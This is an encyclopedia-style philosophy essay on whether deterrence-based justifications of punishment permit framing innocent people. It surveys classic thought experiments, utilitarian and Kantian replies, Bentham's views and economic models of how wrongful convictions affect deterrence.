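# Punishing the innocent under deterrence-based justifications of punishment

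## Deterrence, punishment and innocence

According to deterrence theory, punishment is justified because it discourages wrongdoing. A state threatens to fine, imprison or execute people who break the law, and carries out the threat when they do, so that fewer people will break the law in future. The best-known objection to the theory starts from cases like this one. After a series of murders in a city, the police cannot catch any of the killers, but the prosecutor can frame a man he knows to be innocent. Everyone will believe the man is guilty, and his execution will deter the people who would have committed the next murders. If discouraging murder is what justifies punishment, the prosecutor seems justified in having him executed.

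In 1947 the philosopher E. F. Carritt used a case of this kind to argue against utilitarianism, the view that the right act or institution is the one that produces the most happiness. John Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) quoted the case to answer it. The case's force depends partly on what "punishment", "deterrence" and "innocent" mean.

### What counts as punishment

The standard definition dates from the 1950s. Antony Flew (1954), in *The Justification of Punishment*, proposed five conditions. Stanley Benn, in *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, restated them, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart adapted them to the criminal law. On Hart's version, which Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, treats as the classical one, a standard case of punishment meets these conditions:

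1. It involves pain or something else that people normally find unpleasant.
2. It is for an offence against legal rules.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
4. Human beings other than the offender administer it, and do so intentionally.
5. It comes from an authority that belongs to the legal system whose rules the offence broke.

Flew gives examples of what the conditions exclude. A term at an old-fashioned boarding school may be nastier than a spell in prison, but it is a punishment only if someone sent the child there for an offence. Venereal disease may be a penalty of promiscuity, but it is not a punishment because no person inflicts it. A man who beats up his brother's attacker takes revenge, because he has no special authority to punish. Many later writers add that punishment expresses condemnation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's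 *Legal Punishment* (2001), this distinguishes punishment from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket.

The words "or supposed" allow the standard case of punishment to include innocent people. Without them, a court that convicted the wrong man in good faith would not have punished him, even if he spent twenty years in prison. But the phrase leaves open who must believe that the person is an offender. Thomsen takes it to be the punisher, which excludes the framed man from the standard case because the prosecutor knows he is innocent. He would still be included if the public's belief were enough. Flew thought it pedantic to insist, about a single case, that nobody can be punished for something they did not do. But he doubted that a whole system of making scapegoats suffer would deserve the name of punishment, even if officials pretended that the scapegoats were offenders.

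Flew thought that people can use the word "punishment" correctly even when one of the listed conditions fails. Hart, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, allowed for "sub-standard or secondary" cases, including the punishment of people whom nobody even supposes to be offenders. He called it a "definitional stop" to answer the objection by saying that only offenders can, by definition, be punished, and he thought this answer was a mistake. Even if the hanging doesn't count as punishment, we still have to ask whether the prosecutor may go through with it.

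### How a threat deters

*Deterrent Punishment in Utilitarianism* (Sverdlik 2022) describes the deterrent part of the criminal law as, in effect, a system of threats that the state announces to everyone. On this account, a threat deters someone who is thinking of committing a crime when she forms a belief about how likely she is to be punished and how bad the punishment would be, concludes that the crime is too risky, and for that reason chooses not to commit it.

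Sverdlik draws on Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who worked out the utilitarian theory of punishment in 1789, and on Bentham's idea that people weigh gains and losses by their probability. In the simplest version, let $g$ be what the person expects to gain from the crime, $s$ the badness of the punishment for her, and $p$ the probability she gives to undergoing it. The threat deters her when

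$$p \cdot s > g.$$

If a burglary is worth 40 units to her and a prison term would cost her 100, she stays at home as long as she puts the chance of punishment above 40 per cent. The $p$ here is her own estimate. The police may catch nine burglars in ten, but if she believes that they catch one in ten, the threat fails. If they catch one in ten and she believes the opposite, it works. (Bentham thought that timing matters too, since people may care less about a pain that lies a year away.)

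This psychology is simplified. Sverdlik now thinks he once oversimplified Bentham's view, because Bentham believed that people sometimes act from benevolence or malevolence as well as from self-interest. Critics of deterrence also point out that many offenders act on impulse. According to the evidence the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, punishment seems to deter to some extent, and the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the sentence.

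Deterrence works by threat, so Benn regarded each punishment the state carries out as an admission of failure. If the threat deterred everybody, there would be no suffering to justify. The state punishes the people the threat failed to deter so that others will keep believing the threat.

General deterrence is the effect of this threat on the public. Special deterrence is its effect on someone who has already been punished and does not want to be punished again. A prison sentence can have both effects, but hanging the framed man can have only the first. Carritt recognized this when he conceded that the victim would have been less likely than a real felon to commit such a crime later, though he thought the hanging would deter perfectly in all other respects.

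Punishment can also reduce crime without deterring anybody. Incapacitation takes away the opportunity to offend. Even a fanatic whom no threat could deter cannot burgle houses from a locked cell. Reform changes the person by altering his moral outlook or, on a broader use of the word, by teaching him a trade or breaking his drug habit. Benn distinguished reform from special deterrence by motive. A criminal who concludes that crime does not pay has been deterred by his own experience, while a reformed one refrains because he thinks the crime wrong. Unlike general deterrence, neither incapacitation nor reform gives the prosecutor much of a reason to hang a man who was never going to murder anyone.

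### Deterrence, consequences and desert

Penal consequentialism is the view that only the consequences of punishment can justify it. Deterrence is one of those consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists incapacitation, reform, reassurance for people who fear crime, and the satisfaction of those who want to see wrongdoers suffer, which may keep them from taking private revenge. A penal consequentialist must weigh these benefits against the burdens on prisoners and their families, the cost to taxpayers, and the damage that heavy imprisonment can do to a community's own ways of keeping order. She must also ask whether a gentler measure would reduce crime just as much. She might therefore favour a sentence that deters nobody if it confines a dangerous man, and oppose one that deters very well if its burdens are too great.

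A deterrence theorist need not be a consequentialist. Some defend deterrent punishment as a kind of self-defence by society. Zachary Hoskins, in *Deterrent Punishment and Respect for Persons*, defends deterrence as an aim but adds constraints against punishing the innocent and against punishing the guilty too much. Sverdlik goes further in *Kantianism, Consequentialism and Deterrence*, arguing that Kantian ethics, which forbids using people merely as means, accepts punishing to deter just as consequentialism does. In Hart's mixed theory, the good effects of punishment justify having the institution, while a separate principle of justice forbids deliberately punishing the innocent. The prosecutor's case is therefore the most serious problem for those who think that good effects alone also decide whom to punish. Anyone who adds a separate rule to protect the innocent avoids the conclusion but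 has to explain where the rule comes from, since deterrence alone does not supply it.

Retributivism is the main rival to deterrence-based justifications of punishment. Its positive form is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did, and that this is itself a reason to punish them, whatever the consequences. Its negative form is only the limit that nobody should be punished unless they deserve it, or more than they deserve.

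### Who counts as innocent

In the debate about deterrence, an innocent person is usually someone who did not commit the offence for which officials penalise them, such as a man who has been framed. But the word has other senses, and an argument about one sense may not apply to the others.

A person can do what the charge describes without having broken any law. Suppose a shopkeeper sells fireworks in March, parliament bans their sale in June, and a court then fines him for the March sales. Rawls's definition of punishment excludes this fine, because he requires the statute to have been in force when the person acted. Flew was willing to call it punishment, however improper, because he wanted to separate questions about words from questions about ethics.

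A nurse who injects a drug that somebody else has mislabelled may kill her patient without being at fault. She has done something the law forbids, but she had no way of knowing. People who act by accident or while insane are also not at fault. Whether such people are proper objects of punishment depends on how one reads the third condition. Flew required only that the person be an offender. Thomsen's version requires that the person be morally responsible for the wrong, or that the punisher suppose so, and the nurse is not morally responsible.

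The innocent also include people who have not yet committed an offence. A man may be planning a robbery for next week, or may be certain to commit one, and still be innocent of robbery today. Philosophers call a penalty that comes before the offence "prepunishment". Benn, who listed the standard charges against utilitarians, linked the charge of prepunishment to the aims of prevention and reform, and the charge of framing innocent people to deterrence.

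Conversely, a person can be legally guilty but morally innocent, as under the laws Sverdlik mentions against witchcraft and against helping fugitive slaves. Bentham, in *The Rationale of Punishment* (published in English in 1830), called punishment "groundless" when nobody has done anything that ought to have been an offence. The remedy there is to repeal the law. Repeal would not help in the prosecutor's case, because murder ought to be a crime and he has picked a man who did not commit it.

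### How innocent people come to harm

Courts sometimes convict an innocent person by honest mistake, because misleading evidence convinces the judge and jury. Any court that convicts on less than certain proof runs this risk, so a retributivist who wants the guilty punished has to accept it just as a deterrence theorist does. Honest error is therefore not a special objection to deterrence. Rawls claimed in a footnote that an innocent person can be punished only by mistake, and that deliberately "punishing" one always involves fraud.

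A second kind of harm arises when the law makes one person answer for another's act. Bentham called this "mis-seated" punishment and sorted the English examples in *The Rationale of Punishment*. It is vicarious when someone suffers in the offender's place, as when the law took a suicide's property and so punished his widow and children. It is transitive when it passes from the offender to people connected with him, as when descendants suffered along with a guilty ancestor. It is collective when a whole body of people is punished because the culprit is probably among them, and random when it falls on a complete stranger, such as a buyer who lost both his money and the land because the seller had secretly committed a crime. Bentham did not count it as random punishment when officers draw lots to decide which mutinous soldiers to punish, because all the soldiers are presumed guilty and the draw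 pardons some of them at random. He thought that penalties on an offender's family did little good even as an example, observing in the same work that the wife or child suffers out of sight, and that those who do hear of it feel pity and begin to suspect the law of injustice.

Families also suffer when the law punishes only the guilty person. Almost anyone who goes to prison leaves behind people who love him or live on his wages. The judge foresees this harm but does not aim at it. Bentham thought it could never be enough reason to withhold punishment, because then the state could punish almost nobody. But in *The Rationale of Punishment* he told judges to settle first what sentence would be enough for a man with no connections, and then to reduce it for the offender's family, because their suffering is bad in itself and adds to his own. A man whose wife has separated from him because he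 ill-treated her gets no reduction on her account. If the sentence takes the offender's money, his innocent dependants and creditors have a claim on it before the treasury does. Bentham noticed that one could define punishment to exclude the family's suffering, and he dismissed this as "but a question of words", since the reasons for sparing them would be just as strong.

The prosecutor's act differs from all of these because he knows that the man is innocent, convicts him anyway and intends him to suffer. He also has to lie, which Benn stressed when he compared framing an innocent man with detention under Regulation 18B, the British wartime rule that let the government lock up members of a subversive party without charge. Benn thought that the detention may or may not have been right, but that nobody claimed the detainees were guilty of a crime. Rawls invented the word "telishment" for an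 institution that would authorise officials to do what the prosecutor does.

The classic objection to deterrence theory concerns an official who knowingly convicts an innocent person because the conviction will deter others, as in Carritt's example. Bentham's complaints about punishing families do not apply here, because the framed man suffers in public and nobody pities him, since everyone takes him for the murderer. Bentham's general rule does not clearly forbid the conviction either. It says that the law should never inflict mis-seated punishment where it is avoidable, but may inflict it where avoiding it would do more harm than good. He counted punishment of the innocent as avoidable whenever officials can punish the guilty sufficiently instead, and he believed that, apart from the harm to families, they can do this wherever they can tell the innocent from the guilty. In Carritt's example,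 officials can tell that their man is innocent, but they have no guilty man to hang.

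## The argument that deterrence can justify punishing an innocent person

Carritt's example describes a single hanging. To turn it into an objection to a whole theory, a critic needs an argument like this one:

1. A penalty is justified if its effects are good enough, and they are good enough when no alternative would do better.
2. A penalty deters people because they believe that the person who suffers it is guilty. It would deter them just as well if he were innocent and they believed the same thing.
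3. So there can be a case in which convicting an innocent person has better effects than anything else officials could do.
4. In that case, officials would be justified in punishing an innocent person.
5. But nothing can justify officials in punishing an innocent person.

The last two claims contradict each other. Critics conclude that good effects are not enough to justify a penalty, and therefore that penal consequentialism is false. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Problem of Punishing the Innocent* (2011) gives a similar argument against theories that justify punishment by prevention, deterrence, moral education or emotional relief for victims. It suggests that only a purely rehabilitative theory might avoid the objection.

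### Frightening criminals and satisfying a mob

In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, C. S. Lewis attacked the view that the only legitimate reasons for punishing someone are to cure him or to deter others. He argued that a punishment deters only if the public concludes that anyone who does the same thing will suffer in the same way. They will conclude this when an innocent man is punished, as long as they think he is guilty, but not when a guilty man is punished whom they think innocent. Lewis added that any modern state can fake a trial, so when officials urgently need to make an example of somebody and cannot find a guilty person, punishing an innocent one will serve the purpose.

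Lewis expected readers to ask why he assumed rulers would be so wicked. He answered that he was assuming good rulers who acted consistently on the theory. He argued that punishing an undeserving man is wicked only if righteous punishment means deserved punishment, and his opponents had abandoned that view.

In 1963, the philosopher H. J. McCloskey used a different case, in which the sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. In another version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Punishment* quotes, white mobs are killing black people after a black man has raped a white woman, and the police are letting them. A utilitarian visitor who was near the scene of the rape could end the killing by giving false evidence against a particular black man.

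Philippa Foot describes a similar case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Rioters holding five hostages demand that a judge find the culprit for a crime, and threaten bloody revenge on one section of the community if he does not. Nobody knows who committed the crime, and the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing someone.

Lewis's and Carritt's cases are about deterrence, but in McCloskey's and Foot's cases the rioters stop because they have got what they wanted. If the sheriff could calm the town by spreading a convincing rumour that the culprit had drowned while escaping, he would no longer need to hang anyone. The rumour would be much less useful to Lewis's officials, who need the public to see what the law does to criminals.

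The riot cases therefore count against utilitarianism and any penal consequentialism that includes public order among the benefits of punishment, but not directly against the view that only deterrence justifies punishment. Someone who held that view could condemn the sheriff, because he hangs an innocent person to appease people rather than to deter them, but could not answer Lewis in the same way.

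The riot cases also involve giving in to a threat. Foot describes a tyrant who will torture five people unless we torture one. If we only had to compare the number of victims, anyone could make it our duty to do something terrible by threatening to do something worse. For this reason, a judge might refuse to frame a man. Lewis's officials cannot refuse on the same grounds, since future murderers are not demanding anything from them.

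Writers often fail to distinguish the two kinds of case. Philosophical Disquisitions treats deterrence as the goal for much of its discussion, but its main example is a sheriff whose townspeople will turn violent unless he executes a man called Jack. Frederick Rosen complains of a related confusion in *Classical Utilitarianism from Hume to Mill*. He thinks McCloskey failed to separate the problem of whom a theory of punishment allows the state to punish from the general problem of sacrificing one person's happiness to increase everyone else's.

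### Whether the secret would keep

One might object that deterrence depends not only on belief but also on a reliable connection between crime and punishment. Philosophical Disquisitions compares this to conditioning an animal, which is hard to do if the unpleasant stimulus arrives whatever the animal does. Bennett (2002), in *Punishment*, argues that the threat of punishment gets weaker when people can offend without risk, and also when they are at risk even if they don't offend.

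Lewis could accept all of this. The connection has to hold in people's minds, and if they take the framed man for the murderer, his hanging looks like one more instance of it. (The real murderer is an exception. He knows that someone else has been hanged for his crime, and that the police have probably stopped looking for him.)

Utilitarians have more often replied that framing an innocent person would in practice do more harm than good. Bennett explains why innocence matters indirectly even to someone who cares only about the future. The innocent man remembers that he did nothing, and there is probably other evidence of his innocence. If the state imprisons him, he will be bitter. If the evidence comes to light, people will learn that the courts convict those they know to be innocent. Smart, in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, a book he shared with his critic Bernard Williams, added that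 the resulting loss of confidence in the law could be far worse than the deaths of hundreds of people.

Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, defended utilitarianism partly by comparing how much the sheriff can know about each outcome. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sprigge argued that we have excellent grounds for predicting that framing a man will make him and his family miserable, but the prediction that it will stop the riots rests on a hunch about these particular rioters. A sensible utilitarian therefore gives more weight to the better-supported prediction and refuses to bear false witness.

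Sprigge's point may be even stronger for deterrence. The sheriff can see the crowd outside his office, but an official who hopes that one more execution will prevent murders next year has to guess how an unknown number of strangers will respond to hearing about it.

McCloskey answered by changing the story so that the sheriff has first-rate evidence that nobody will ever find out. One can add equally good evidence that the riots will happen if he does nothing and will stop if he hangs the man. Smart admitted that McCloskey could always strengthen the case in this way until a utilitarian had to say that the sheriff must frame the man. He also agreed with McCloskey that utilitarians could not avoid this conclusion by judging rules instead of single acts, since an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. Rawls and Hart both hoped to avoid this result by separating the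 justification of the institution from the justification of particular punishments.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a further answer to Sprigge. Even if he is right that framing the man would do more harm than good, it would be wrong mainly because the man did not commit the crime, and a theory that condemns it only because of the risks gives the wrong reason. This answer does not require any assumption about secrecy. But it will persuade only those who already think that guilt matters in itself, which a convinced utilitarian denies.

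### Accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians accept that it could be right to punish an innocent person. McCloskey wrote that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian he knew of who was "happy" to accept this. Smart protested that he was not happy about it. He thought a consistent utilitarian had to admit that he might one day be obliged to act unjustly, but he hoped the occasion would never arise. He saw nothing inconsistent in this hope, because injustice causes misery and a utilitarian should therefore want as few situations as possible in which it is the lesser evil.

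Smart thought his opponents also had to accept an unpleasant conclusion. If injustice really were the lesser evil, they would have to let hundreds of people die painfully to avoid committing it. He also tried to explain why we would recoil from a sheriff who did what utilitarianism required. A man tough enough to frame an innocent person for good reasons might do it for bad ones, so a utilitarian could prefer to be someone who couldn't bring himself to do it, and to live among people who couldn't either.

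Lewis predicted that a consistent deterrence theorist would have to dismiss any distaste for punishing the innocent as a leftover from retributivism. He meant this as a criticism, but some utilitarians can agree with it. Philosophical Disquisitions considers the possibility that using the word "innocent" begs the question, because it assumes ideas of responsibility and desert that a utilitarian may reject. If nobody is responsible for what they do, as hard determinists believe, then nobody deserves punishment, and all punishment is a harm that only its benefits can justify. A serious drawback of this reply is that it makes guilty people no more blameworthy than innocent ones.

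It is also doubtful that punishing the innocent is wrong in every possible case. Even Hart, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allowed that an extreme case might justify it, so long as we act "with the sense of sacrificing an important principle". Some people who reject utilitarianism would let an official kill one innocent person to save the world. The philosopher Howard Simmons, whose book is discussed in Philosophical Disquisitions, defends a utilitarian theory by pointing out that our confidence that punishing the innocent is wrong weakens in these extreme cases. If we really believed what the sheriff case stipulates about the riots, we might be less sure that the sheriff should let them happen.

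A critic can concede that something could justify punishing an innocent person and still keep most of the objection. Suppose that hanging an innocent man in secret would deter two murders and have no other important effects. Most people who would let the sheriff hang him to save the whole world would not let him do it to prevent two murders. But if only the total of good and bad effects matters, two lives outweigh one. Hart and Smart also disagree about cases where the sheriff is right to hang the man. Hart holds that the sheriff has sacrificed a principle of justice, whereas Smart holds that he has caused less suffering than any alternative would have.

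### What invented cases can show

Sprigge also objected to McCloskey's method, arguing that many of the examples were fanciful and that this weakened them considerably. He did not find it surprising that utilitarianism sometimes clashed with ordinary moral feeling, because if it never did, it could not be used to criticise the morality people already have.

Smart had once gone further and was inclined to test his reactions to particular cases by his general principle, attributing any conflict to his upbringing. In science we give up a theory when it conflicts with observation, because observations are usually more secure than theories, but Smart saw no reason to think his feeling about the sheriff's case was more secure than a general feeling of benevolence. He recognised, however, that upbringing might equally explain why people approve of the general principle, and admitted that McCloskey's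 example made him somewhat sympathetic to the opposite method. He suspected that no ethical theory could satisfy all our attitudes, since we may have acquired inconsistent ones.

Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that a moral theory may only have to give the right answer in situations that are likely to arise, not in every logically possible world. This would help a utilitarian who wanted a guide for legislators, but not one who claimed that good effects are what make a punishment right, because that claim also applies to unlikely situations. If the sheriff's secrecy removes every bad effect and the hanging still seems wrong, then something other than its effects seems to make it wrong.

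Bennett's version of the objection uses a real case, so it avoids any worry about unlikely stories. He suggested thinking of a real criminal whose punishment you support and asking whether the fact that he committed the crime is directly relevant to your support. Most people say it is, even when they are thinking calmly and theoretically, but a utilitarian can treat the crime only as evidence about what punishing the man will achieve. A utilitarian might still dismiss most people's answer as the product of upbringing.

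Williams, writing in the same volume as Smart, thought examples should do more than elicit reactions. He thought we should ask whether we accept utilitarianism's way of looking at the question before asking whether we agree with its answer. In the sheriff's case, a utilitarian starts by estimating the chances of discovery and the number of deaths. Many people would find it disturbing that he needed to make these estimates at all.

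### Using a person as a means

Followers of Immanuel Kant explain what is wrong with framing someone by appealing to the rule against using people merely as means. The University of Maryland's *The Doctrine of Double Effect* takes this rule to forbid using someone without his consent. The framed man has not agreed to be hanged, and the officials hang him only to change other people's behaviour.

An example in Foot's essay helps show what using someone involves. The driver of a runaway tram can steer it onto a track where it will kill one man, or leave it on a track where it will kill five. Most people think he should steer towards the one, yet they are appalled at the idea of the judge killing one man to save five hostages. The doctrine of double effect explains this by distinguishing what someone intends, either as his goal or as a means to it, from what he merely foresees. The judge's plan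 requires the framed man's death, so if the man proves hard to hang, the judge must make sure he dies some other way. The driver has no need to kill the man on the track if he clings to the wall and survives.

Foot once accepted this explanation but came to prefer another, that our duty not to injure people is generally stronger than our duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge can avoid injuring anyone, but he proposes to injure one man to help others. The corruption of justice makes his act worse, but Foot did not think it was the whole explanation, because we would still be horrified if a private citizen killed an innocent man and passed him off as the criminal.

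Both explanations also seem to condemn punishing the guilty if the purpose is to deter. *The Moral Basis of Punishment* retells the story of an eighteenth-century horse thief who complained to Judge Burnet that it was very hard to hang a poor man for stealing a horse. The judge replied that the man would be hanged so that horses would not be stolen. Like the framed man, the thief had not agreed to this, and the court was injuring him to protect the owners of other horses. Lewis wrote that to punish a man as an example is to use him as a means to someone else's end, and that this would in itself be "a very wicked thing to do". He thought it became acceptable only because the man deserved his punishment, which had to be settled before anyone considered the example he would set.

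If using someone as an example is always wrong, the objection condemns all deterrent punishment. If desert makes it acceptable, then desert, not deterrence, explains the difference between the thief and the framed man. Bennett thinks this second answer explains very little. Saying that an offender deserves punishment just means that his guilt is a direct reason why we may punish him, which is what we wanted explained. To do better, a deterrence theorist needs a fact about the thief, other than that he deserves to suffer, that makes it fair to use him as an example. Some theorists propose the fact that he helped create the danger that his punishment reduces.

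### Whether Bentham's theory permits it

Rosen believes this debate has misrepresented the utilitarians it began with. Bentham wrote at length about which acts should be crimes and how severely to punish them, but according to Rosen he never seriously considered punishing the innocent. In Bentham's theory, people are punished for breaking a law, so punishment implies guilt.

Rosen traces the accusation to the British Idealists, philosophers influenced by Hegel who rejected utilitarianism in the late nineteenth century. F. H. Bradley remarked that utilitarians could discuss whether it would be right for 99 men to hang the hundredth because they found it convenient. The other leading Idealists did not develop the charge, but in Rosen's account they separated deterrence from the rest of utilitarianism. This made deterrence look like a complete and rather barbarous theory that needed retribution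 to restrain it.

A. C. Ewing's *The Morality of Punishment* (1929) then gave the debate its modern form. Ewing treated retribution, deterrence and reform as rival justifications and found each inadequate. He thought the decisive objection to deterrence was that it permits punishing the innocent. W. D. Ross, who wrote the foreword to Ewing's book, repeated the objection in 1930. McCloskey relied on Ross, and Smart agreed with McCloskey about what utilitarians must say.

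Rosen thinks the charge fails against Bentham for two reasons. First, Bentham, like other penal consequentialists, did not consider deterrence alone, and he weighed the benefits of punishment against the pain of the person punished. Second, he judged penal practice by secondary principles rather than by working out the effects of each act. One was that punishments should be proportionate to the harm done by crimes. Rosen infers that where there is no harm there is no crime, and so no punishment.

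A theory that counted only deterrence could justify framing a man to prevent a few burglaries, but Bentham's could not, because it also counts the man's pain. Counting that pain does not protect the man in Carritt's example, however, because his death prevents several murders. The principle of proportion does not protect him either, since the murders were real crimes that did great harm, and hanging was the usual penalty. If the officials have made a mistake, it is that they hanged someone who did not commit the murders.

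Rosen says only that the principle would "generally" exclude punishing the innocent. Bentham justified his secondary principles by their usefulness, so he would need a further reason to follow one when breaking it was more useful. Bentham's rule against mis-seated punishment makes an exception for such cases. Rosen may well be right that Bentham never meant to defend framing people. But McCloskey's claim was about what the principle of utility implies, and Rosen's history does not refute it.

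### The innocent people every system convicts

A deterrence theorist can also accuse her critics of inconsistency, since they too support courts they know will sometimes convict innocent people by mistake. Kolber (2018) notes in *Punishment and Moral Risk* that writers commonly put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90, 95 or 99 per cent confidence. Suppose a court is 95 per cent sure that each person it convicts is guilty, and its confidence is accurate. Of every 1,000 people it sends to prison, about 50 will be innocent. The state could spare them by closing the prisons, or spare most of them by demanding stronger proof. It does neither, partly because crime would then increase. A retributivist who supports this system seems to be letting innocent people suffer for the good of everyone else.

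Kolber thinks that retributivists are in an even worse position, because they need to be sure of more than who committed the crime. They must believe that people have free will, that suffering is an appropriate response to wrongdoing, that the state is entitled to inflict it, and that this particular sentence is proportionate. He counts nine such claims, including the claim that the defendant did it. If a retributivist is 95 per cent confident of each, and the claims are independent, her confidence that all of them are true is

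$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63.$$

This is far below the standard she would demand for guilt. A consequentialist also has doubts, but she weighs the risk of punishing wrongly against the risk of leaving people unprotected, so she has less reason to insist on near certainty before punishing anyone.

The obvious reply is that a court foresees its mistakes but does not intend them. Foot's crowbar example provides a test. If new evidence clears a prisoner, an honest court releases him without losing anything it was trying to achieve. A prosecutor who had framed him to deter others would have to suppress the evidence, because his plan depends on people still believing the man is guilty. This test clearly distinguishes the two cases, but they are harder to separate on Foot's own theory, since a court that convicts the wrong man also injures him while protecting other people.

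In *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, a reply to Kolber, Atiq defends a retributivism that absolutely forbids punishing someone while knowing or intending that the punishment is undeserved, but doesn't absolutely forbid imposing a risk of undeserved punishment. He compares the penal system to a vaccine that prevents a disabling disease but will certainly kill someone if enough people take it. Offering the vaccine to everyone may be acceptable, but giving it to a particular person whom we know it will kill is not. Similarly, a man punished by a court that knows he is innocent has a much stronger complaint than a man who faced some risk of a mistaken conviction.

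Kolber answered with an example in which a new policy would save a million lives a year but cause 100 more innocent people to spend their lives in prison. If it matters so much whether we can identify them, a retributivist who favoured the policy ought to cover her ears when someone offers to read out their names. Atiq agrees that this would be absurd, because she would be keeping herself ignorant on purpose, but no such list exists when courts make honest mistakes. He admits that it can be hard to say when people are responsible for their own ignorance. A state that kept old evidence in storage and refused to pay for tests that would clear some of its prisoners would be rather like the retributivist who covers her ears.

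Atiq's rule prohibits what the prosecutor does in the original case, because he knows the man is innocent. It would also prohibit framing a man chosen by lot, since the prosecutor would know whom he was framing by the time of the trial. But suppose the prosecutor fabricates evidence against a suspect he thinks is as likely to be guilty as innocent. He does not know that the punishment is undeserved, and he does not intend it to be. Atiq believes the absolute prohibition allows punishment at 50 per cent confidence overall, so it would not rule out this conviction. Atiq has other reasons for wanting strict proof at trial, including that it makes legal institutions more legitimate and directs the threat of punishment at the right people. The second reason depends on what the public believes, so a prosecutor who could keep the fabrication secret would not have to worry about it.

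## Whether punishing the innocent weakens deterrence

Bennett argues that the threat of punishment weakens when law-abiding people are also at risk. Economists express this point as a simple inequality, which helps show how many innocent people a state could punish before the threat stopped working.

### Why obeying the law has to pay

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to commit a burglary. Let $b$ be her gain from it and $s$ the badness of the penalty for her. Let $q_G$ be the chance, as she sees it, that a court will penalise her if she commits the burglary, and $q_I$ the chance that a court will penalise her if she does not. She expects $b - q_G s$ from the burglary and $-q_I s$ from staying at home. If she is self-interested and cares only about these expected amounts, she stays at home when

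$$(q_G - q_I)\,s > b.$$

The simpler condition $p \cdot s > g$ assumes that people who obey the law are never punished. If they sometimes are, deterrence depends on how much breaking the law raises a person's chance of punishment, and the condition becomes $(q_G - q_I) \cdot s > g$. When courts punish people regardless of what they do, $q_G$ equals $q_I$ and the left side is zero, so even a terrible penalty deters nobody who would gain from breaking the law.

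Suppose a would-be burglar values a burglary at 20 and the penalty at −100. If she has a 30 per cent chance of being punished if she commits the burglary and no chance otherwise, her expected loss of 30 exceeds her gain of 20, so she doesn't commit it. If innocent people face a 15 per cent chance of the same penalty, the burglary only raises her expected loss from 15 to 30. That increase is less than her gain, so she commits it.

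The economist Ivan Png analysed judicial error in this way in 1986 and showed that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally, according to Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*. Adding a percentage point to $q_I$ lowers deterrence as much as subtracting one from $q_G$. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports that Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell added in 1994 that errors also discourage people from useful activities. For example, a surgeon might give up surgery if she could go to prison however careful she was.

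The inequality assumes that innocent and guilty people receive the same sentence. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, drops this assumption and compares $b$ with $q_G s_G - q_I s_I$, where $s_G$ and $s_I$ are the sentences for the guilty and the innocent. A judge who doubts a defendant's guilt may convict but give a lighter sentence, which reduces the damage to deterrence. Sarel found that American defendants whom the courts later exonerated had received lower sentences than other convicted defendants. But a framed person may look guiltier than a real criminal, and Sarel mentions framing as one way an innocent person could get a heavier sentence.

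### Frequent errors and rare ones

When $q_I$ is 0.15, the courts punish about one law-abiding person in seven. A prosecutor who wants to make an example of someone would need to frame far fewer people.

Imagine a city of 100,000 people with 333 robberies a year, of which the police solve 50. A potential robber who follows the news puts his chance of punishment at 0.15. With a penalty of 100, the threat counts for 15, so he commits a robbery worth 20 to him. Officials now secretly frame 50 innocent people for unsolved robberies. He hears of 100 convictions instead of 50 and raises his estimate to 0.30. A resident's risk of being framed is 50 in 100,000, or 0.0005, which takes only 0.05 off the threat. Deterrence has risen from 15 to

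$$(0.30 - 0.0005) \times 100 = 29.95,$$

and the robber stays at home.

Half the people this city convicts of robbery are innocent, but each resident's chance of being framed in a given year is only 1 in 2,000. If the robber's estimate stayed at 0.30, officials would have to frame 10,000 people a year before the threat fell to 20 and stopped deterring him. The condition therefore rules out a system that punishes innocent people very often, but not one that frames people rarely and in secret.

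Isaac Ehrlich noted in 1982 that a false conviction could strengthen deterrence. As Rizzolli and Stanca explain his point, would-be offenders who do not know the facts may think the courts are letting fewer guilty people go, when the courts are actually convicting more innocent people.

While the framings remain secret, even 0.05 overstates the loss, because the robber doesn't know to subtract anything. If he learned the truth, he would subtract the 0.05 and also stop counting the framed men as robbers, and the threat would fall to 14.95. By this calculation, exposure would leave the threat almost as strong as it was before the framings. In practice, exposure could do more harm, since people who hear of 50 framings may suspect hundreds, and may also doubt the honest convictions.

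The risk may also be uneven, because it is easier to frame a man who already has a criminal record. If officials chose all 50 from a group of 250 known offenders, each would have a one in five chance of being framed, and the threat to him would count for only 10. These are the people the city most needs to deter, and they may well learn from the framed men's friends that the men were innocent. But this calculation assumes that a man who commits a robbery can no longer be framed for another.

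### Convicting the wrong person

Lando (2004) argues in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* that this assumption is usually false. He distinguishes mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. If the police measure a car's speed wrongly, they may fine a driver when nobody was speeding, so a driver who keeps to the limit loses part of the benefit of doing so. If they misread the number plate in a photograph of a speeding car, they fine the wrong person, so a driver may have to pay for someone else's speeding whether or not he speeds himself.

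The same is true of robbing a bank. If a man decides not to rob it, nobody will investigate him for that robbery, because there will not have been one. A court may convict him of another person's robbery, but it might have done that anyway. Let $q$ be his chance of punishment for his own crime and $r$ his chance of punishment for someone else's. His choice depends on

$$\big((q + r) - r\big)\,s = q\,s,$$

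and $r$ drops out.

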